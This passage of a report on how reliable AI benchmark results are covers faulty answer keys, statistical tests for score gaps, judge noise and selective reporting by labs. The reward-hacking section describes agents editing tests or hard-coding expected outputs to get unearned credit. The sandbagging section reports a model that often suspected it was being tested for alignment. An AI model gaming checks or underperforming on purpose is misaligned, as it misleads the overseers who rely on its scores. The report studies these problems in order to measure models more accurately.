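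The way the makers chose questions probably increased the share with wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that they kept questions that leading models had failed. A model also appears to fail when it is right and the answer key is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the makers keep the other 190. They also keep the 50 with wrong keys, because the models' answers don't match. The share of questions with wrong keys has risen from 5% to 21% (50 of 240) before expert review begins.

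Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Almost three-quarters were therefore repaired or left uncertain, but not all of these necessarily had wrong answers, since some repairs probably affected only the explanation that accompanies the answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they made up about a quarter of the benchmark, which is in the same range as the two earlier estimates.

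Their work also suggests an easy way to find errors. The models' confidence was strongly associated with mistakes in the question or the answer key, so a lab can start by checking tasks where several models confidently give the same "wrong" answer. Experts still have to decide whether that answer is correct, because several models can make the same mistake. Most of the reviewers' colleagues on the project work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so Qwen scores on the revised benchmark should be labelled as in-house results.

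### The FrontierMath corrections

Errors can survive careful review by mathematicians. Epoch AI originally had a sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a corrected version in June and put the final figure at 42%.

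| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed similar. The old scores still understated how close models were to finishing the benchmark. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old Tiers 1–3 was about 57%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% may have been close to the maximum. Faulty problems also shrink the score differences between models. Two models that solve 90% and 80% of the sound problems would have scored about 52% and 46%, which reduces a ten-point lead to six points.

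It is harder to tell how much the corrections raised any one model's score. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, gives GPT-5.5 about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The first figure matches 17 correct answers on the 48 private problems. The corrections and removals alone could have raised the score to at most 29 out of 41, or 70.7%, if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected and all seven that it removed, and then solved every corrected one. The reported 72.5% is slightly higher, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the new score at about 75%. Something else therefore probably helped, such as a different harness or budget. The 35.4% is also the score that OpenAI reported at launch, so the old and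 new results may come from different testers.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, and five model configurations gained credit. The other was in the question itself, so the models had to answer it again. Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10%. That saved money, and one problem is worth only about two points, but the weaker models didn't get a chance to answer the corrected question.

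Labs can also bias a comparison by choosing which tasks to check for faults. In the repaired shared harness, Lab A's model solved 389 of the 500 tasks and Lab B's solved 383. Suppose Lab A reviews only the 111 tasks its model failed and removes 20 as faulty, including eight that Lab B's model had passed. Lab A's score rises to 81.0% (389 of 480) and Lab B's to 78.1% (375 of 480), so Lab A's lead grows from 1.2 points to 2.9. Lab A should review every task that either model failed. It should also review a sample of the tasks both models passed, because some tests accept wrong answers.

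### Credit without the work

Reward hacking means getting credit through a flaw in the task or scorer without doing the intended work. A coding agent might edit the tests so they always pass, or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have shown that a system can score highly on several well-known agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

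A lab can catch the crudest flaws by running an agent that does nothing. If the agent scores above zero on tasks that require work, the scorer is awarding unearned credit. The original tau-bench would have failed this check because it counted empty replies as successes on some tasks. To find subtler flaws, someone has to read transcripts of successful runs, starting with unusually quick successes and those on the hardest tasks. A monitoring model can help sort the transcripts, but people should check a sample of the runs it clears as well as those it flags.

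Reward hacking can greatly inflate a benchmark result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and OpenAI reports that accepting only the legitimate ones reduced the estimate to about six hours. Disqualifying a few runs may have been enough to cause this drop, because an estimate this long probably depends on a small number of successes on the longest tasks.

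The lower figure is the better headline, but it may slightly understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task for every model would show whether it could. If a rerun is too expensive, the lab should count the hacked runs as failures, explain what it treated as a hack, and publish both figures.

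### Errors that make a model look worse

Refusals lower a score without showing that a model lacks the ability. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 chemistry tasks, gets 15 wrong and refuses 25. It scores 60% overall and 80% on the tasks it attempted. The 80% may overstate its ability, since the refused tasks could be harder than the others. Without refusals, it would have scored between 60% and 85%. A lab should publish all three counts, and a safety team should consider that the model might be able to solve as many as 85% of the tasks.

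Broken environments have a similar effect. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and most problems with such errors are marked wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a published score of 2%. If all eight affected problems were marked wrong but Grok 4 could have solved them, it would have scored 19% without the errors. That is very unlikely for a model that solved only one of the other 40, but readers can judge for themselves because Epoch AI published the number of errors.

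Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored between 99.6% and 100% on the sandbagging tests. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison runs. The good scores are only partly reassuring, because the model might have answered honestly only because it suspected a test. A lab can run a test with and without an incentive to fail and publish both scores. If they differ, the lab can treat the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, but it can't correct for sandbagging by adding points.

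### Applying the same checks to every model

A lab must apply the same checks and exclusions to all the models it compares. If a task is faulty or its answer has leaked to any of the models, the lab should drop it for all of them. A run that exploits a scoring shortcut counts as a failure only for the model that used it, but the lab has to review every model's successes with the same care. The lab should set these rules before it knows how they affect the ranking, and publish a list of the excluded tasks with the reason for each.

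Suppose Lab A follows this advice. It reviews every task that either model failed and finds 32 faulty ones, including the 20 it found earlier. It then drops 28 more tasks because at least one model can reproduce the fix from memory. Finally, it reads the transcripts of both models' remaining successes and disqualifies 11 by its own model and 5 by Lab B's.

| Stage | Lab A's model | Lab B's model | Lab A's lead |
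|---|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | 77.8% (389 of 500) | 76.6% (383 of 500) | 1.2 points |
| Without the faulty tasks | 80.6% (377 of 468) | 80.1% (375 of 468) | 0.4 points |
| Without the leaked tasks as well | 79.5% (350 of 440) | 80.2% (353 of 440) | −0.7 points |
| With hacked runs counted as failures | 77.0% (339 of 440) | 79.1% (348 of 440) | −2.0 points |

Lab A's score has barely changed, from 77.8% to 77.0%, but its model is now behind Lab B's. If Lab A had checked only Lab B's runs for reward hacking, the final scores would have been 79.5% for Lab A and 79.1% for Lab B, and Lab A could have announced a narrow win.

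## Deciding whether a difference is larger than the noise

Even when two models are tested on the same tasks under the same conditions, the higher score may be due to luck. Suppose the benchmark's owner releases a version with 500 new tasks, and both models attempt every task once in the repaired shared harness. Lab A's model solves 400 (80.0%) and Lab B's solves 385 (77.0%). Before Lab A writes that its model "outperforms" Lab B's, it should work out how likely chance is to produce a three-point gap between two equally good models.

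*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic, set out many of the methods now in use. They are standard in other sciences, but AI developers tended to print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was statistically significant.

### Two sources of chance

A test contains only some of the tasks its makers could have written, and a different selection might have raised or lowered the model's score. The model may also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

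The sources of noise that matter depend on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) separates two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, so only variation between runs makes it uncertain. Generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar to those in the test, so the choice of questions also makes it uncertain.

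Suppose one model always solves the same 400 of the 500 tasks and always fails the other 100. It would score exactly 80% on every run. A second model has an 80% chance of solving each task. Its score would typically vary by about 1.8 points between runs, but its average would be the same on any other set of similar tasks. Either model could solve 400 tasks in a single run, so one run isn't enough to tell them apart.

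"Better at fixing bugs" is a claim about generalized accuracy, which is harder to support. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The claim also depends on treating the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, not from a random sample of all programming work, so the statistics can at best support a claim about similar tasks.

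### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, with one attempt at each, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or 2.5 points. (Epoch AI gives 2–3% for the scores it used to check labs' self-reported results.) A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 80% to 90%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

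The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Scores near 85% on GPQA Diamond each have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the standard error of the difference between two of them is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 7 points, to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

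This formula suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, its intervals are too wide because they include the random variation from choosing the test questions.

### Comparing two models task by task

With the same formula, the standard error is 1.8 points for Lab A's 80.0% and 1.9 points for Lab B's 77.0%. The standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z, which has to exceed 1.96 for significance at the 95% level. Here z is 3.0/2.6, or about 1.2, so Lab A's lead could easily be due to chance.

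That calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. The results for each task contain more information.

| | Lab B's model solves it | Lab B's model fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model solves it | 375 | 25 |
| Lab A's model fails it | 10 | 90 |

A paired comparison uses the difference on each task.

1. Give each task +1 if only Lab A's model solved it, −1 if only Lab B's did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (25 − 10)/500 = 0.03, which is the three-point gap.
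2. Find the variance of these differences. The average of their squares is 35/500 = 0.07, and subtracting 0.03² leaves 0.0691.
3. Divide by the number of tasks and take the square root: √(0.0691/500) = 0.0118, or 1.2 points.
4. Divide the gap by this standard error. z is 3.0/1.18, or about 2.5, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points.

Lab A's lead is now statistically significant, although neither score has changed. The unpaired calculation in effect assumes that the models' successes are unrelated. If they were, Lab A's model would be the only one to solve about 92 tasks, and Lab B's the only one to solve about 77. In fact, the models mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and their results differed on only 35. The significance can be checked by treating those 35 tasks as coin flips, since two equally good models would be equally likely to win each one. A split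 at least as uneven as the observed 25 to 10 would then occur about 1.7% of the time.

Nobody could have worked this out from the two totals. If Lab A's model had solved 65 tasks that Lab B's missed, and Lab B's had solved 50 that Lab A's missed, the scores would still be 80.0% and 77.0%, but the standard error would be 2.1 points and z would be 1.4. A lab that publishes its result for every task therefore lets anyone compare its model more precisely with any other model tested on the same tasks.

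Publishing these results is practical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used public task-by-task results from 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for the variation between runs on each task as well. If the tasks are secret, the lab can number them and publish only the passes and failures. Failing that, it can publish the correlation r between the two models' results, because

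paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

In this example r is 0.80, which gives 1.2 points again.

A lab can also use the paired variance to calculate how many tasks a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d at the 95% level, it needs about 7.85 × variance/d² tasks. With a variance of 0.0691, detecting a three-point gap takes about 600 tasks, so the 500-task benchmark is slightly too small. Miller gets 969 questions because he assumes the models agree less often.

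### What repeated runs can and can't fix

Averaging several runs reduces the variation between runs but not the variation from the choice of questions. Suppose the 1.8-point standard error on Lab A's score would be 1.0 point if it came only from variation between runs. Averaging five runs shrinks that part to 1.0/√5, or about 0.4 points. That is the whole standard error for benchmark accuracy. The standard error for generalized accuracy falls only from 1.8 to 1.5, because it also includes the variation from the choice of questions.

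A tester who runs 500 tasks five times should average the five attempts at each task, then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages, because repeated attempts at a task give information only about that task. A common mistake is to treat the attempts as 2,500 separate questions, which would give a standard error of 0.8 points, about half the correct figure.

Repeated runs can make a small test much more precise when models' answers vary between runs. In Miller's 198-question example, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further runs would help much less, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

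Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers more consistent. At temperature zero, a model might always get a true-or-false question right if it normally does so 60% of the time, and always get one wrong if it normally answers it correctly 40% of the time. Repeated runs would agree, but the model's scores would vary more from question to question, and its average score could shift.

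With repeated runs, a lab can also fit a statistical mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. An AI model with ability 2 then has an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method treats the questions' difficulties as a sample from a wider distribution and estimates its spread.

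Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which a lab should check and disclose.

Mixed models also separate the variation between runs from the variation between questions. NIST compares two sets of problems, one about reading tables and one about logic, on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the logic score, and extra questions would reduce it more for the table score. The paired calculation is simpler and usually enough for comparing two models on one benchmark.

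### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each task is a separate draw from the pool. Reading tests often break this assumption because they ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.

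Grouping also matters when a benchmark generates many versions of one problem. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate variations of grade-school questions. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each set used 100 different templates and 9.2 points when it used ten templates with ten versions of each.

Coding tasks from the same project are much less alike. Across the 129 systems, differences between projects typically explained only 3.4% of the variation in which SWE-bench Verified tasks a system solved. But even a small correlation can noticeably increase the standard error when groups are large. A textbook correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the share of variation between groups. With about 42 tasks in each of 12 projects, the factor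 is about 1.5, and the standard error on Lab A's score rises from 1.8 points to 2.8. Lab A needs this correction if its claim extends to other projects, but not if it covers only similar tasks from the same 12.

Allowing for grouping can also make a significant lead no longer significant. Suppose that in one project Lab A's model alone solves 16 tasks and Lab B's alone solves one, and that the models solve equal numbers of tasks in each of the other 11 projects. The totals are still 400 and 385. To allow for grouping, we subtract the average difference (0.03) from each task's difference, add up the results within each project, square the 12 totals and add the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by 500, is the new standard error. It is 2.9 points, up from 1.2, and z falls to about 1.0. Lab A's model is better on that one project, but there is no evidence that it is better on the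 others.

With few groups, the correction is unreliable. When Qiu resampled whole projects to build 95% intervals, the intervals contained the true score 82% of the time with four projects and 53% with two. To address this, Qiu estimates ρ from other systems' published results. In most designs, ten systems were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new system to within about 3%, although individual systems varied.

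How results are grouped can determine whether models can be ranked. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, using 100 versions of the prompt. All the models were clearly distinguishable when they counted every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation, but when they treated the subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

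### Scores near 0% or 100%

The usual formula for the standard error fails at the extremes. It gives zero for a model that gets every question right, even though the model could still get the next one wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and found that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow in general, not only at the extremes. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

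They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41 on the revised FrontierMath Tier 4, the usual formula gives an interval from 93% to an impossible 102%, while the Wilson interval runs from 87.4% to 99.6%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely is almost the same, from 87.4% to 99.4%.

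Claude Fable 5.1's score on the same test corresponds to 36 correct answers out of 41. If each score comes from one pass through the problems, either Astra solved four problems that Fable missed and Fable solved none that Astra missed, or those counts were five and one. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second. A lead of almost ten points on 41 problems is therefore too small to establish that Astra is better at problems of this kind.

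Safety teams face the same difficulty when measuring rates near zero. If a model never misbehaves in 50 independent runs, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its misbehavior rate is 7%. A report of "0%" should always include the number of runs.

### Noise from judge models

A judge model often grades open-ended test answers, and its verdicts can change when it grades the same answers again. Suppose 30 of 300 answers are borderline and the judge is equally likely to pass or fail each one. This variation alone would give the score a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.25)/300, or 0.9 percentage points. A lab can measure the variation by having the judge grade a fixed set of answers several times. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting on AI systems in high-stakes fields, used 15 judge runs on 18 reports and reported the judge's spread alongside the spread among human reviewers.

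Repeated grading can't reveal a mistake the judge makes consistently. If the judge passes the same 20 wrong answers every time, every run will give the same score, 6.7 points too high. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites evidence that the same answers can get different scores from different judges, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can have a sizable effect. A lab should have people grade a random sample of each model's answers, and try a judge from another developer if the ranking is close.

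### Many comparisons in one table

The more benchmarks a launch table includes, the more likely it is that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. If two models were equally good on all 20 benchmarks in a table and the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 95% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's correction, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, adjusts for testing several benchmarks at once. The lab sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good, from smallest to largest. With five benchmarks, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, and the lab stops at the first one that fails. Lab A's coding result has a p-value of 0.017, which is below 0.05 and so passes on its own. If it were the smallest of five, it would miss the 0.01 threshold,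 and none of the five results would count as significant.

Counting how many benchmarks a model wins doesn't show whether the differences are larger than the noise. Miller gives a hypothetical example in which one model leads another by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark and trails it by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. Only the lead is statistically significant, because the mathematics benchmark has 5,000 questions, while the others are smaller or consist of translations of the same few questions.

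When a lab ranks many models, it can give each one a range of possible ranks. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, that model ranks somewhere from third to fifth. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 tests, so these results also need a correction for multiple comparisons.

A statistically significant lead may still be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin in advance, such as two points, and testing whether the lead exceeds it. Lab A's interval starts at 0.7 points, so the lab can claim a lead, but not one of at least two points.

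### How often labs report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, though it points out that the other differences weren't necessarily all noise. This is the best-known figure, but it covers academic work, and there doesn't seem to be a systematic count for labs' launch posts.

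There is less evidence on labs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three reports from spring 2025. All three labs used versions of the same virology test, but only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard applied in that review, requires at least a standard error or an interval and also asks for the number of runs.

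In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the computer scientist Arawjo finds that error bars have since become more common, but that most have no clear label and nearly all show one standard error either side, which is a 68% interval. Readers tend to think the true value almost certainly lies within such bars. Anthropic labelled some of its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", which, taken literally, would cover variation between runs but not variation from the choice of problems.

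Even well-labelled error bars can hide a significant difference between two scores. The separate 95% intervals for Lab A (76.5% to 83.5%) and Lab B (73.3% to 80.7%) overlap considerably, although the difference is significant in the paired comparison. A lab that wants to claim a lead should report the confidence interval for the difference.

### Differences in set-up

A confidence interval may leave out the effects of harnesses and budgets, which can move scores by more than the standard error. Lab B's model led by 3.2 points in the unrepaired shared harness, but Lab A's led by 1.2 after the repair. No interval calculated from the original run would have revealed the fault.

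Adding more tasks would do little to make rankings of models more reliable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking would stay the same under new conditions. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

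The limit follows from their formula. Chance effects from tasks shrink as the number of tasks grows, but the advantage a model gets from suiting a particular harness shrinks only as the number of harnesses grows. If that advantage varies as much between models as true ability does, reliability with one harness can't exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, however many tasks are used. With three harnesses, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. This reasoning doesn't depend on their actual estimates, which are rough because most of the benchmarks in their main dataset had only two harnesses.

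Results from matched set-ups still need an interval, because Lab A and Lab B could agree on every setting and still get a three-point gap by luck on a small test. A fixed threshold can't replace calculating that interval. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for presenting evaluation results, flags reports of the same score that differ by more than 5%, and notes that this threshold ignores sampling variance. A five-point gap is within the noise for two separate scores near 85% on GPQA Diamond, but far outside it on a test with 10,000 independent questions.

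Lab A should therefore report the interval and the set-up together: "On these 500 tasks, with one attempt each in the shared harness, our model's solve rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than Lab B's (95% interval 0.7 to 5.3, paired by task). The interval does not account for changes in harness or budget." If Lab A can run another test, it would learn more about which model is better by running both in a second harness than by adding 500 more tasks in the same one.

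## Avoiding selective reporting

A confidence interval can't account for results that the lab left out. A lab can report only correct numbers and still mislead readers if it sees the scores before choosing which benchmarks to show, which version of the model to test, which run or setting to quote, or when to stop re-running a test.

### Which benchmarks get into a launch post

Launch posts share few benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in 2025 releases, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's posts, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the posts they analysed, and the tenth most common in 24.5%. A customer comparing two launch posts may therefore find few benchmarks that both report.

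There are innocent reasons why developers share few benchmarks. The study includes models that produce images, audio or video, and a coding score would be irrelevant for an image generator. New benchmarks also take time to be adopted, and one published in November 2025 could be used for only the few remaining releases in the study. Developers had also started to advertise new skills, such as strategic planning. All 12 benchmarks for that skill were new that year, so developers had no established test to share.

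We can't tell from the counts how much of the rest is selection, because nobody outside a lab sees the benchmarks it ran and left out. Baack and colleagues conclude that labs use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. Their evidence includes LiveCodeBench, which its makers built to test coding. Only 53.7% of launch posts presented it that way, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This suggests that labs present benchmarks with marketing in mind, but it doesn't show that any lab hid a bad score.

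A more direct check is whether a lab ever reports that its new model got worse. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes scores for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 38 of its 40 rows, and Astra does better in all 38. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, got more mixed results. According to The Next Web, it found that Astra did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific Python, long-context reasoning and a set of economically weighted tasks. OpenAI's two long-context rows both show gains.

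OpenAI did report some unflattering findings. Its table includes Artificial Analysis's overall index, on which Astra barely beats Sol (61.2 to 60.9) and trails Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7). OpenAI also acknowledges in the text that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. But an overall index averages gains and losses, so a bank looking for a customer-service model couldn't tell from it that Astra might be worse than Sol for that job.

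A lab can make a model look better just by leaving out results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on 40 benchmarks, and chance typically moves each measured difference by 2 points. About 20 benchmarks will show a gain. If the lab reports only the 12 largest gains, readers will see an improvement on every benchmark reported, averaging about 2.3 points.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

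Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had been privately testing many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Cohere had asked the organisers in November 2024 why its model was getting so few votes, and learned about the private testing in the discussions that followed.

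The study draws on about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, the researchers collected 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025, along with the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on a separate vision leaderboard. LMArena, which ran the site, didn't dispute these counts in its reply.

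The researchers simulated the benefit by creating versions with an average score of 1200 and recording the best score as the number of versions grew to 50. They report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. In another simulation, a company with weaker models overtook a stronger rival by testing several versions while the rival submitted only one.

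"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested the effect of submitting several variants to the real leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, using Cohere's models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's own testing, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

### How much of the gain is luck

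LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores aren't substantially different because their confidence intervals overlap. This is correct, since each interval extends about 21 points either side and chance will often produce a 17-point gap. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher of two equally accurate scores still benefits from chance. Chance is also less likely to explain the 38-point gap between the Aya-Vision-32B versions. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error.

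LMArena's stronger objection, made in a technical note titled *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed scores would vary. The best of many versions may score highest because it was lucky or because it is better, and the simulation doesn't separate the two. LMArena considers the effect of luck small, and temporary because new votes keep arriving. In its own simulation, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points. LMArena considers real improvement a good thing, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

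With n votes against evenly matched opponents, an Arena score has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or about 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. If several versions are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will exceed the true level by luck alone, on average by the following amounts.

| Equally good versions | Excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
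|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The best of 27 equally good versions therefore scores about two standard errors too high. LMArena's estimate that luck adds 11 points with 50 versions looks about right, since it is close to the 14 in the table. Gaining 50 points from 20 versions would require their scores to vary by about 27 points, mostly because of real differences between the versions. The two Aya-Vision-32B versions suggest that differences of this size can occur, though one pair is weak evidence.

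LMArena is less convincing when it treats the real differences as harmless. A company that tests many versions has an advantage over a rival that tests one, because it can choose the version Arena's voters like most. That version may not be the best at anything else. LMArena replied that its policy, published in March 2024, lets every company test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that developers could reasonably have missed this.

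Private testing can also provide training data, because companies see the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues found that Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters, so the gain on the leaderboard could be quite different.

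### What Arena has changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena also shows the range of ranks that each model's confidence interval allows.

New votes reduce the advantage a version gained by luck, but don't remove it if the old votes still count. If a company picks the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions after 3,000 votes each, that version's score starts about 13 points too high. After another 2,000 votes, it would still be about 8 points too high. A score calculated only from the new votes would not have this bias.

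Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither rule. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions, withdraw them and keep the results private. But once Arena starts testing a publicly released model, nobody can stop the test or suppress the score. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, also let companies choose the system prompt (the standing instructions) for a public model. The current policy no longer mentions this.

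### The Llama 4 version that Meta didn't release

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard, which put the model in second place. The score came from "an experimental chat version". The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

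The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and plenty of emoticons. Once LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, it dropped from second place to fifth. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". (The drop to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.)

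Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but only in a sentence about Maverick's value for money, so readers would naturally assume the score applied to the product. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

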